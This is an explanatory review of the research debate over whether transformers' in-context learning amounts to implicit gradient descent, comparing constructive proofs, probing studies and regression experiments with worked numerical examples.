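# Ekin Akyürek and the debate over in-context learning as implicit gradient descent

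## The question, and the experiment by Garg et al. that started it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" will usually answer "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3's accuracy rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, and its developers stressed that these learning curves "involve no gradient updates or fine-tuning".

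That is odd, because a neural network normally learns by changing its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The prompt doesn't change the weights, yet the answers improve as if the network had trained on the examples.

In November 2022 Ekin Akyürek and four colleagues proposed an explanation for in-context learning in transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer might hold a much smaller model in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and fit that model to the examples as it reads them. Akyürek did a PhD at MIT under Jacob Andreas, began the paper as an intern at Google, and is now a research scientist at OpenAI. The paper became one source of the claim that in-context learning is implicit gradient descent. Three months earlier, a group at Stanford had published the experiment that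 made such a claim testable.

### One small dataset, three answers

A transformer turns each item of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the vectors up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to one (the softmax step), and adds a mix of the vectors in those proportions to the position's own vector. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The weights stay fixed after training, so anything the transformer learns from a prompt must be held in its activations, the vectors it computes while processing the prompt.

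Linear regression is about the simplest task a transformer could learn from a prompt. Each example pairs an input x with a label y, and the task is to find the weight w that brings wx closest to y. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a query, 3. The inner model is the single number w, which starts at 0.

Gradient descent moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With N examples, a common way to write the error is

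L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0, the slope of this curve is ½ · [(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = −5. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises w to 0.5, and the prediction for the query becomes 1.5.

Least squares directly computes the w with the smallest squared error, which here is Σxy / Σx² = 10/5 = 2, so the prediction is 6. (When several fits are equally good, this report uses "least squares" to mean the one with the smallest weights.) Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the summed squared error. With a penalty of 1, w is 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67, and the prediction is 5. Ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible predictor when the labels are noisy and the true weights come from a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around zero, even though its prediction looks wrong on data this clean.

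So the same two examples give 1.5, 5 or 6, depending on the algorithm, and a researcher can rule out algorithms from a transformer's predictions alone. But a transformer whose predictions match least squares may still have used gradient descent. Each further gradient step closes a quarter of the remaining gap to w = 2, so the prediction is about 5.66 after ten steps and eventually indistinguishable from 6. With a learning rate of 0.4, it would have reached 6 in one step.

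### What Garg and colleagues did

With a model like GPT-3, it is hard to say whether a task in the prompt is new, because the training text may well have contained something similar. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch only on made-up functions. They also defined a model as able to learn a class of functions in context if, for functions drawn at random from the class, its average error on a new query stays below a chosen level. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) credits them as the first to formalise in-context learning. Their definition concerns only the model's predictions and does not specify the algorithm that produces them.

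Their main model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, tiny compared with language models. For each training prompt, they drew 20 random weights and a series of random 20-dimensional inputs, computed the labels without noise, and trained the transformer to predict each label from everything before it. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, which covered 32 million different linear functions and took about seven hours on a single graphics card.

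Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Twenty examples are enough to determine 20 unknown weights, so least squares reaches an error of exactly 0 after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and least squares picks the smallest. The transformer's predictions stayed close to those of least squares in this case too.

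Two cruder methods did far worse. One averaged the labels of the nearest examples. The other averaged x times y over the examples and used the result as the weights. This is equivalent to one gradient step from zero at a learning rate of 1, although Garg and colleagues did not describe it that way. Even at the best learning rate, a single plain step on data like these leaves an error of about 0.34 after 40 examples. So if the trained transformer was doing gradient descent, it was doing more than one plain step.

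### Could it have memorised the answers?

Garg and colleagues found that the transformer's error was far lower than it could have achieved by the obvious simpler method of storing the functions from its training and looking up the closest one. Picking the best of all 32 million training weight vectors for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times what they measured. They then trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. A perfect lookup would now leave an error of about 0.5, but the model still did almost as well as the original.

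This rules out lookup in their setting, but it doesn't show that training on regression always produces a general method. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training functions, with 8 dimensions and noisy labels. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like a predictor that assumes the answer is one of its training functions, and it failed on new ones. With more functions, it behaved more like ridge regression. They found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below it, further training on the same functions moved the model back toward the predictor limited to those functions, while above it, further training brought the model closer to ridge regression.

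The variety of the training weights matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew the weights from only part of a sphere, a cap around one fixed direction. Transformers trained on a small cap did well inside it but failed outside it. Inside the cap, they beat least squares when given few examples, because they could use the narrow range of possible answers. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre (180 would be the whole sphere), the models suddenly worked everywhere, including on directions absent from their training. Their errors then resembled those of least squares but never reached zero.

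The algorithm a transformer learns therefore depends heavily on its training data, so any claim that "transformers do least squares" or "transformers do gradient descent" needs to specify that data.

### Prompts unlike those in training

A real regression algorithm should keep working when the prompt differs from the training prompts. Garg and colleagues tested this in several ways on their main model, without retraining it.

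| Change to the prompt | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs lie in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| All example inputs share one pattern of signs, the query does not | 0.004 |
| True weights times 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.0278 |
| Inputs times 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 |

The test with sign patterns is evidence against the model using any method based on nearby examples, because hardly any examples are near the query. When Garg and colleagues chose a query at right angles to every example, so that the examples gave no information about it, the model's prediction was close to zero, as it should be. With noisy labels, the error rose temporarily around 20 examples, as is known to happen with least squares. The model did worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It matched least squares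 for the first 10 examples and then stopped improving.

The model's trouble with rescaled inputs, shown in the bottom row of the table, is only weak evidence that it uses gradient descent. Least squares works at any input scale, but gradient descent at a fixed rate may not. If the inputs of the toy dataset are multiplied by 3, the examples become (3, 6) and (6, 12) and the query becomes 9. Least squares still finds w = 2 and predicts 18. One gradient step at the old rate of 0.1 overshoots to w = 4.5 and predicts 40.5, and further steps make the prediction worse. Gradient descent with a rate tuned to the training data would therefore explain the model's trouble, but almost any neural network would also struggle outside the range it trained on.

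In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained over 30 small transformers on one-dimensional functions of the form ax + b, then tested them on wider ranges of a and b. Their 12-layer model was nearly perfect on the training range, but its average squared error was 0.3 when a and b were spread three times as widely and 73.5 when they were spread ten times as widely. At ten times the spread, always answering zero would have given an error of about 199, and least squares would have made no error. The models' predictions seemed unable to go above a ceiling or below a floor, often near the largest and smallest values in training. Naim and colleagues concluded that the models do not use linear regression.

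Naim and colleagues are right that no exact version of a standard algorithm would behave like this. If the labels in the toy dataset double, all three predictions double too, to 3, 10 and 12, because none of the methods limits how large a prediction can be. But a network could approximate least squares, or gradient descent, over the range it trained on and break down beyond it, and their results do not rule this out. Garg et al. found a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with an error more than 40 times higher when the true weights triple. "Least squares" describes these models well only near their training data.

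### Beyond straight lines

Garg and colleagues went on to train separate transformers on three other kinds of function, again with 20-dimensional inputs:

- **Sparse linear functions**, where only 3 of the 20 weights are not zero. The transformer nearly matched Lasso, a regression method designed for such cases, with errors of 0.09 and 0.08 after 10 examples.
- **Small neural networks** with 100 hidden units. After 100 examples the transformer had an error of 0.17, and so did a network of the same design that Garg and colleagues trained on those examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent.
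- **Decision trees** of depth 4. After 100 examples the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. XGBoost improved to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that matters in these trees.

The neural-network result most strongly suggests gradient descent, because such networks are usually fitted that way and the transformer's error matches that of gradient descent. But matching average error is weak evidence that two methods are the same, since they can still make their errors on different queries. The decision-tree result is harder to explain as gradient descent, because the standard ways of fitting a single tree do not adjust its parameters in small steps. Garg and colleagues did not know what method their transformer had found for trees, and suggested that analyzing it might yield a better algorithm for learning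 them.

### From which functions to which algorithm

Garg et al. had shown which functions a transformer can learn in context, and suggested studying the algorithm inside it as future work. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) did so in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, using much of Garg's training set-up. They proved that a transformer can carry out steps of gradient descent and of ridge regression, and compared trained transformers with both. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), at ETH Zürich and Google, were working on the same hypothesis. They first posted *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* in December 2022, a month after Akyürek's paper, which they described as "work done in parallel". They stated the hypothesis as fact in their title, while Akyürek and colleagues had put it more carefully.

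Popular accounts were even less careful. *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, Zewe's (2023) MIT news article on Akyürek's paper, opens by saying that the study shows how large language models like GPT-3 learn from a few examples, though the transformer in the experiments had trained only on regression. Akyürek told Zewe that the idea of a model within a model "could explain almost all of the learning phenomena" in large models. Yet Munich NLP's notice for his December 2022 talk, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, lists among his findings both that the transformer architecture can learn by internal gradient descent and that trained transformers "do not learn in-context by gradient descent".

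Those two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. One question is whether any setting of a transformer's weights would make it run gradient descent. Another is whether transformers trained on regression learn to run it. A third is whether pretrained language models run it, since they were trained on ordinary text and in-context learning came as a by-product.

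## Proofs that a transformer can run a learning algorithm

Akyürek and colleagues proved by construction that attention and feed-forward networks are enough to carry out gradient descent. They chose a transformer's weights by hand and showed that the resulting network carries out the algorithm.

Earlier proofs had shown that transformers can approximate almost any function of a sequence, but those proofs generally required very high precision, very deep networks or an external memory tape. The new result required only a network of modest size.

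### Four operations and a gradient step

The construction treats the vector at each position as a notepad with numbered slots, most of them empty at the start. Four operations act on the slots:

- **Move** copies numbers from one position's vector to a later one's.
- **Multiply** takes the product of two matrices, vectors or single numbers stored in the same vector.
- **Divide** divides stored numbers by the absolute value of another.
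- **Affine map** multiplies stored numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and can add a constant.

Each operation takes one layer. For a move, attention has to pick out a single position, although softmax normally spreads its shares over many. The hand-chosen weights give the right position such a high score that its share is almost exactly one. Multiplication is harder, because a feed-forward network has no step that multiplies two of its inputs together. But it does have a curved activation function, GeLU, and for small a and b

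ab ≈ √(π/2) · [GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)]

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.0195, close to the true product of 0.02. The network can keep the error small by scaling numbers down before multiplying and scaling the result back up afterwards. Division relies on layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread.

These operations are enough for gradient descent on one example (x, y) at a time:

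w′ = w − 2α[(w·x − y)x + λw]

Here α is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of a ridge penalty. The prompt alternates inputs and labels, so x and y start out at different positions. The network then works as follows:

1. Move x to the position that holds y.
2. Compute w·x and subtract y, which gives the error.
3. Multiply the error by x.
4. Combine the result with w to get w′.
5. Move w′ to the query's position and multiply it by the query's input to get the prediction.

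The toy dataset has the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3. If w starts at 0, with no penalty and 2α = 0.1, the error on the first example is −2, so the first update raises w to 0.2 and the prediction for the query to 0.6. The error on the second example is then −3.6, and the second update raises w to 0.92 and the prediction to 2.76.

Theorem 1 is the general version, for inputs with d dimensions. A transformer can carry out one such step with a number of layers that doesn't depend on d and a hidden size (the number of slots in each vector) that grows in proportion to d.

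Each additional example needs more layers. The full chain for one example has nine operations and takes nine layers, so the 40-example prompts in the experiments by Akyürek and colleagues would need more than 300. The deepest transformer they trained had 16 layers, so their trained models cannot have been running this exact chain on every example. The theorem gives a sufficient size, and a cleverer construction may be smaller.

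### Ridge regression from the same parts

Akyürek and colleagues also built ridge regression, which needs no gradients. Its solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where each row of X is one example's input, y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix. The difficult part is the inverse. The Sherman–Morrison formula avoids computing it from scratch by correcting the old inverse each time a new example x arrives:

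(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

On the toy dataset with a penalty of 1, A and its inverse both start at 1. The first example lowers the inverse to 1/2, and the second lowers it to 1/6. Multiplying 1/6 by Σxy = 10 gives w ≈ 1.67 and a prediction of 5. This is the exact ridge solution, reached in two updates without a learning rate.

By Theorem 2, a transformer can do one such update with a constant number of layers and a hidden size of order d². The hidden size must be larger than for the gradient step because each vector now holds a d × d matrix. For a 20-dimensional problem like the one Garg and colleagues used, the gradient step takes 83 slots in each vector and the ridge update takes 1,303, not counting those that track positions.

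Theorem 1 is therefore no better as evidence that in-context learning is gradient descent than Theorem 2 is as evidence that it isn't.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

von Oswald and colleagues found a much shorter construction. They put each example's input and label together in one vector and dropped the softmax step, which leaves linear self-attention. The scores between positions then act directly as weights. They can be negative, and they don't have to add up to one.

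Their Proposition 1 is that some setting of the weights makes one such layer equivalent to one gradient step on all N examples at once. In this setting, the score between two positions is the dot product of their inputs. Each example passes on its error under the inner model's starting weights, and the layer multiplies the total by η/N, where η is the learning rate. If the inner model starts at zero, the prediction is

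ŷ = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query)

In the toy dataset, the query's scores with the two examples are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6. Weighting the examples' labels by these scores gives a prediction of (0.1/2)·(2·3 + 4·6) = 1.5, the same as one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent first computes w = 0.5 and then multiplies it by the query, whereas the attention layer multiplies the query by each example's input before summing.

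With softmax, the match would no longer hold, because the scores of 3 and 6 would become weights of about 5% and 95%. The layer would then return a weighted average of the labels, about 3.9 before any rescaling.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the inner model's new prediction from each label, so the labels 2 and 4 become 1.5 and 3. A second layer with the same weights uses these remainders and adds (0.1/2)·(1.5·3 + 3·6) = 1.125 to the prediction. The new total, 2.625, equals the prediction after two gradient steps, and K layers give K steps. No vector in this network holds w, which matters to anyone who searches a transformer's activations for an inner model.

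von Oswald and colleagues then relaxed two of their assumptions. If a feed-forward network first transforms the inputs, the attention layer can fit a linear model to the transformed inputs, and so learn functions that are not straight lines. And if inputs and labels arrive at separate positions, as they did for Garg and colleagues, one extra attention layer can pair them up.

| | Akyürek and colleagues | von Oswald and colleagues |
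|---|---|---|
| Examples used in each gradient step | One | All |
| Layers for each step | Nine | One |
| Parts of the transformer used | Attention and feed-forward networks | Attention only |
| Softmax | Kept | Dropped |
| Inner model's weights | Stored in the activations | Only implied by the changed labels |
| Accuracy | Approximate | Exact |

The shorter construction is easier to look for in a trained network because it specifies what a single layer's weights should be, but it leaves out the softmax that standard language models use. The longer one keeps the standard parts, but training seems unlikely to produce such an elaborate chain of operations. Critics later objected that real language models' weights are also far less sparse than it requires.

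### Context as a change to the weights

In both constructions, the researchers start with an algorithm and look for weights that would run it. In *Learning without training* (Google Research, 2025, revised 2026), Dherin, Munn and colleagues instead start with a transformer block whose weights could be anything and work out which change to those weights would have the same effect as the context.

Let a be the vector that the feed-forward network receives when the query stands alone, and a_C the vector it receives when the context comes first. The network begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. Removing the context makes no difference to the output if W changes by

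ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose a = 2, a_C = 3 and W = 4. Then ΔW is 2, and the new weight times the old input (6·2) equals the old weight times the new input (4·3). When a and a_C are vectors, ΔW is a matrix of rank 1, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Other changes to W would also work, but this is the smallest. In a standard block, a skip connection also carries the attention output past the feed-forward network, so one of the block's biases (constants that it adds) must change too.

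Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a 10-layer transformer trained on regression. They ran it once with the context and once without the context but with the changed weights. The outputs of its blocks agreed to about one part in a million. Because the algebra is exact, this agreement is more a check on rounding errors than a new finding.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the prompt, to later blocks and to a more realistic arrangement of layer normalisation. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adapted it to the designs behind language models such as Llama and Google's Gemma. They asked a small Gemma 3 model for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. When they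 removed the prompt and recalculated the weights for every new token using 32-bit numbers, the model chose exactly the same words as before. With less precise 16-bit numbers, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

The equivalence held even though the Mars prompt contained no examples to learn from. It also holds for an untrained transformer with random weights. So the equivalence can't by itself explain why trained transformers learn from examples. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

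### Is the weight change gradient descent?

As the context grows one token at a time, the formula gives a weight matrix for each context length. Dherin and colleagues proved that each change from one matrix to the next has the form of a gradient step. They also conceded that this follows from the algebra alone, because one can write any series of additive updates as gradient descent on some loss.

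Any change in a weight can be written as a gradient step on some loss, so writing it that way shows very little. If a weight moves from 5 to 3 and then to 8, with a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss 2w and the second is a gradient step on the loss −5w. Both losses were chosen afterwards to produce the moves, and because they are straight lines, neither has a minimum for the weight to approach. To show more, the loss would have to measure something relevant, such as the error on the prompt's examples.

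Dherin and colleagues proved this for one case, linear attention with suitable hand-chosen weights, where the formula reduces to one gradient step on the squared error. This result is again close to Proposition 1. For softmax attention, they relied on an experiment. They took a transformer already trained on regression and calculated the weight change equivalent to a growing list of examples. Separately, they fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples. Test error fell similarly with both methods, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

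The falling error is weak evidence because the calculated weight change reproduces the transformer's own predictions, so the error has to fall if the transformer learns from its prompt by any method. The similar directions are more informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee them, but they come from a model trained on regression.

ΔW also differs from fine-tuning in that it changes with each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. In a single-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues approximated these many changes with a single one, fitted to up to 100 queries, and it carried over well to new queries.

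### From possible to learned

Researchers have built other methods into attention besides gradient descent and ridge regression. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) constructs attention weights that imitate a policy-gradient update, a method from reinforcement learning, for prompts that list earlier answers with their scores. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Each additional algorithm that a transformer can run makes a proof about any one of them weaker evidence of which it uses.

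None of these constructions shows that training finds such weights. Akyürek and colleagues wrote that their theorems concern the size needed to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm, and von Oswald and colleagues doubted that training would find their particular construction. Some proofs go further. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), for example, proves that one gradient step is the best a single layer of linear self-attention can do, but this doesn't establish that training will reach the optimal weights.

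## Experiments on small transformers trained for regression

To find out which algorithm transformers learn in training, Akyürek and colleagues trained them on regression and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. They used 8-dimensional problems instead of Garg's 20-dimensional ones, but kept the same 40 examples per prompt and 500,000 training steps. The most accurate of the network sizes they tried had 16 layers and 512 entries in each vector.

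Their main measure was the squared prediction difference. They gave the transformer and a textbook method the same examples and query, squared the difference between the two predictions, averaged over many prompts and divided by the number of dimensions. On this scale the labels have a variance of about 1. Unlike average error, this measure shows when two methods make errors on different queries.

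### The large models matched least squares

With noiseless labels, the difference between the predictions of the 16-layer transformer and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The transformer's predictions were further from those of ridge regression, one gradient step on all the examples, and a single pass that took one gradient step per example. They were furthest from those of methods that average the nearest examples.

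With noisy labels, the best ridge penalty is σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the true weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied both, and each time the penalty that best matched the transformer was the optimal one.

They then varied the depth, again without noise, and looked at prompts with too few examples to determine the weights. A one-layer transformer was closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

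A gradient step was the best description of only the weakest model, and it did not describe that model well. Yet the paper is a standard citation for the gradient-descent view. Von Oswald and colleagues, for instance, summarised it as showing that trained transformers match the performance of models obtained by gradient descent.

The trained networks were also more compact than the hand-built ones. For 8-dimensional problems, the construction for a gradient step needs 35 slots in each vector and the one for ridge regression 235. Trained transformers came close to ridge regression with only 16, so they didn't lay out their computation as the proofs do.

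### Why final predictions can't settle the matter

These results don't rule out gradient descent, because Akyürek and colleagues compared the transformer with only one step or one pass of it. On the toy dataset, gradient descent eventually reached the least-squares answer. If it starts from zero, it reaches that answer even when several fits are equally good. Each step adds a combination of the example inputs to the weights, so the weights are always such a combination. The only perfect fit of that form is the one with the smallest weights, which is the least-squares answer in this case.

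Gradient descent that stops early often resembles ridge regression. In the toy dataset, six steps at a rate of 0.1 bring w to 1.64, and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 1.67. The change with depth, from a gradient step to ridge regression to least squares, is therefore roughly what one would expect if deeper transformers ran more gradient steps. A faster method that reaches the same solution would fit the change too, so telling the two apart requires looking inside the network.

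### Probing for an inner model

In a preliminary experiment, Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small models trained to read a chosen quantity out of another model's activations. They probed a transformer that solved 4-dimensional problems for the moment vector, Σyᵢxᵢ, and the least-squares weight vector, which are 10 and 2 respectively in the toy dataset. The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the same order in which both of their constructions would compute them.

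A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the transformer encodes these quantities less directly than the constructions do. A flexible probe might do some of the computation itself, but the same kind of probe did badly on the input layer, so it can't have done all of it.

As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on a task in which every true weight was always 1, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. When they gave this model ordinary prompts, the probes did much worse. The quantities the probes recovered from the original models therefore seem to come from learning in context, not merely from passing examples through a transformer.

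Finding the moment vector in the transformer doesn't distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression or least squares, though. The first gradient step from zero is proportional to the vector, and the other two methods multiply it by an inverse matrix. Probing also doesn't show whether the transformer uses the information the probe reads. Testing that would require altering the encoded weights and checking whether the predictions change to match, and the paper doesn't include this experiment.

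### Weights that match gradient descent

von Oswald and colleagues, who doubted that training would find Akyürek's construction, tested their own by looking at the weights themselves. They trained one layer of linear self-attention on 10-dimensional problems with 10 examples each. For comparison, they built a layer by hand to carry out one gradient step at the best learning rate.

On 10,000 new problems, the two layers made almost identical predictions. Their weights also matched after a correction for scale, which is legitimate because doubling one of a layer's weight products and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same error as both.

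The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, its error grew just as that of gradient descent with a fixed learning rate did. When von Oswald and colleagues applied the layer repeatedly, both it and gradient descent diverged. After they shrank the updates by the same factor, both methods improved steadily for 50 steps. Shared failures are better evidence than shared successes that the layer implements gradient descent, because any good method succeeds on easy data.

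This is the most direct evidence that any transformer learns gradient descent, but a single layer of linear self-attention can learn little else. One gradient step is provably the best it can do. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2024) that an idealised form of training reaches the best weights.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Two layers of linear self-attention with shared weights beat two gradient steps, and five layers with separate weights beat five. von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce these models with a variant that they called GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer of GD++ changes the inputs:

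x ← (I − γS)x, where S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

S measures how much the example inputs vary in each direction, and γ is a number tuned to fit the trained model. Suppose S is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. Plain gradient descent needs a small learning rate to avoid overshooting in the first direction, which makes it slow in the second. With γ = 0.05, the transformation multiplies inputs by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.95 in the second, so S becomes 2.5 and 0.9. These values are much closer together, so a larger learning rate works for both directions.

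For the five-layer model, GD++ needed a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. Its predictions then matched the transformer's almost perfectly. The weights were harder to compare because the simple correction for scale no longer worked, so the evidence for this model comes mostly from its behaviour.

The match with gradient descent was weaker when the models used standard transformer components. A single softmax attention head could not equal one gradient step, but two heads did much better. Von Oswald and colleagues explained that for small scores, e^z is about 1 + z, so softmax adds an unwanted constant to each score, which a second head can subtract. The trained heads did roughly this, but still had trouble matching the error of gradient descent. Layer normalisation also increased the error and weakened the match.

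### Counting steps per layer

A standard transformer might still run an iterative algorithm, with each layer improving on the previous layer's prediction. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured how fast the predictions improve across layers. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on Garg's 20-dimensional problem, froze it, and trained a new output step for each layer to turn its activations into a prediction. For each layer, they then looked for the number of steps of a known algorithm that would give errors most similar to that layer's.

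Their main candidate besides gradient descent was the iterative Newton method. It is a second-order method, which means that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. It keeps an estimate M of the inverse of S and improves it by

M′ = 2M − MSM

The weights are then M times the moment vector. In the toy dataset S is 5, so M should approach 0.2. If M starts at 0.1, each iteration of the method squares the remaining relative error, whereas each step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 removes a quarter of it.

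| Newton iterations | w | Gradient steps from zero to get at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.992 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.99997 | 39 |

The number of gradient steps roughly doubles with each Newton iteration. (In one dimension, a learning rate of 0.4 would reach the answer in one step, but no single rate does this when S differs between directions.)

Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in the transformer. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the transformer's progress grew exponentially with depth. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps, which would be impossible if each layer took one gradient step.

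They repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, choosing new directions for each prompt. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the original data. But they had trained this transformer on such inputs. Garg's model, which was not trained on them, did worse, although a general Newton method would have worked well on them.

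Fu and colleagues don't claim that transformers run this exact method. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed the same steady correspondence with the layers. They also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. That construction performs one iteration per layer in the main part of the network, but they had measured three per layer in the trained model, so the trained model can't have been using it.

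Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest, since both groups found that deep transformers beat plain gradient descent. GD++ also uses curvature. Each of its layers replaces S with (I − γS)S(I − γS), which contains S³, so the highest power of S triples with each layer. That power grows only in proportion to k over k plain gradient steps, and roughly like 2ᵏ over k Newton iterations. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues noted that Vladymyrov and others had since found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method and its speed. Whether to call such a method gradient descent is partly a question of terminology, but plain gradient descent at one step per layer doesn't fit the deep models.

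### Does the method work on unfamiliar data?

All these comparisons assume that a transformer trained on regression has learned some general algorithm. Naim and colleagues doubted this because their models predicted poorly when the weights were larger than in training. With weights spread ten times as widely, their 12-layer transformer had a squared error of 73.5, while averaging the labels of the three nearest examples gave 4.0. Training on wider ranges helped, but it made the models less precise on the original range. A 12-layer model without feed-forward networks did as well as the full one, so the problem isn't specific to either design.

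In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on 20-dimensional problems whose inputs always lay in one 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested it on inputs that were no larger but lay in the 10 dimensions at right angles to that subspace. Least squares and gradient descent treat all directions alike, but the transformer did well in the subspace it had trained on and badly in the other. The results were very similar when they restricted the true weights, rather than the inputs, to a subspace.

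Garg's model had passed what looks like the same test, on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, but it had trained on the whole space, so no direction was new to it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives similar evidence. A GPT-2 model trained on multiples of a single cosine function did worse as the test functions mixed in other cosines. When the test functions were combinations of the training functions, the error was negligible, even for combinations that had zero probability of appearing in training.

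The failure shows that training on half of the space doesn't produce a method that works on all of it. It is weaker evidence about what the transformer does within the familiar half. The transformer had no training inputs in the missing directions, so its first layers may distort such inputs before any regression begins. Hill and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation, in which the transformer ignores the unfamiliar part of each input and runs least squares on the rest, because that would have produced different errors from those they saw.

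They could also tell from the activations whether a prompt was familiar. For prompts like those in training, the final activations varied mainly along the same two directions. A test based on this pattern accepted 94% of prompts from the training subspace and 19% of those from the other subspace, and the transformer tended to make smaller errors on prompts that showed the pattern more strongly. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes these findings as "consistent with memorization in place of algorithm execution". That goes too far if "memorization" means storing answers, because the transformer solved problems with new weights as long as the inputs were familiar.

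Hill and colleagues also object that the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's, even on familiar data with more than 20 examples. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found a similar gap. Their transformers' error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent's, and they traced part of the difficulty to multiplying numbers precisely.

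This rules out an exact implementation. But with noiseless labels, least squares has zero error apart from rounding, so any approximation will look far worse by this measure. Fu and colleagues saw progress slow in the last layers of their own model, and suggested that once the error is very small, training does little to make those layers carry out the algorithm precisely.

Zhang and colleagues found that more complex transformers performed better on changed inputs than a single linear layer did, especially after training on prompts whose input distributions varied.

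### The number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues found that the number of training functions determines whether a transformer relies on memorised functions or behaves like ridge regression. The ideal memorising predictor averages the training weights according to how well each fits the prompt.

Suppose training contained only w = 1 and w = 4, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt is the toy dataset. Neither weight fits the examples well, but w = 1 fits far better, so the memorising predictor relies on it almost entirely and predicts 3 for the query. Ridge regression predicts 5, and the correct answer without noise is 6.

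Above the threshold between the two, the transformers behaved like ridge regression even on the training tasks, where the memorising predictor would have had a lower error. They could therefore solve new problems because they had not reached the optimum of their training. Larger networks needed more functions to cross the threshold, and weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, lowered it. Goddard and colleagues likewise found that transformers trained on a limited cap of directions could outperform the optimal predictor for that cap on directions outside it, because they hadn't fitted the cap perfectly.

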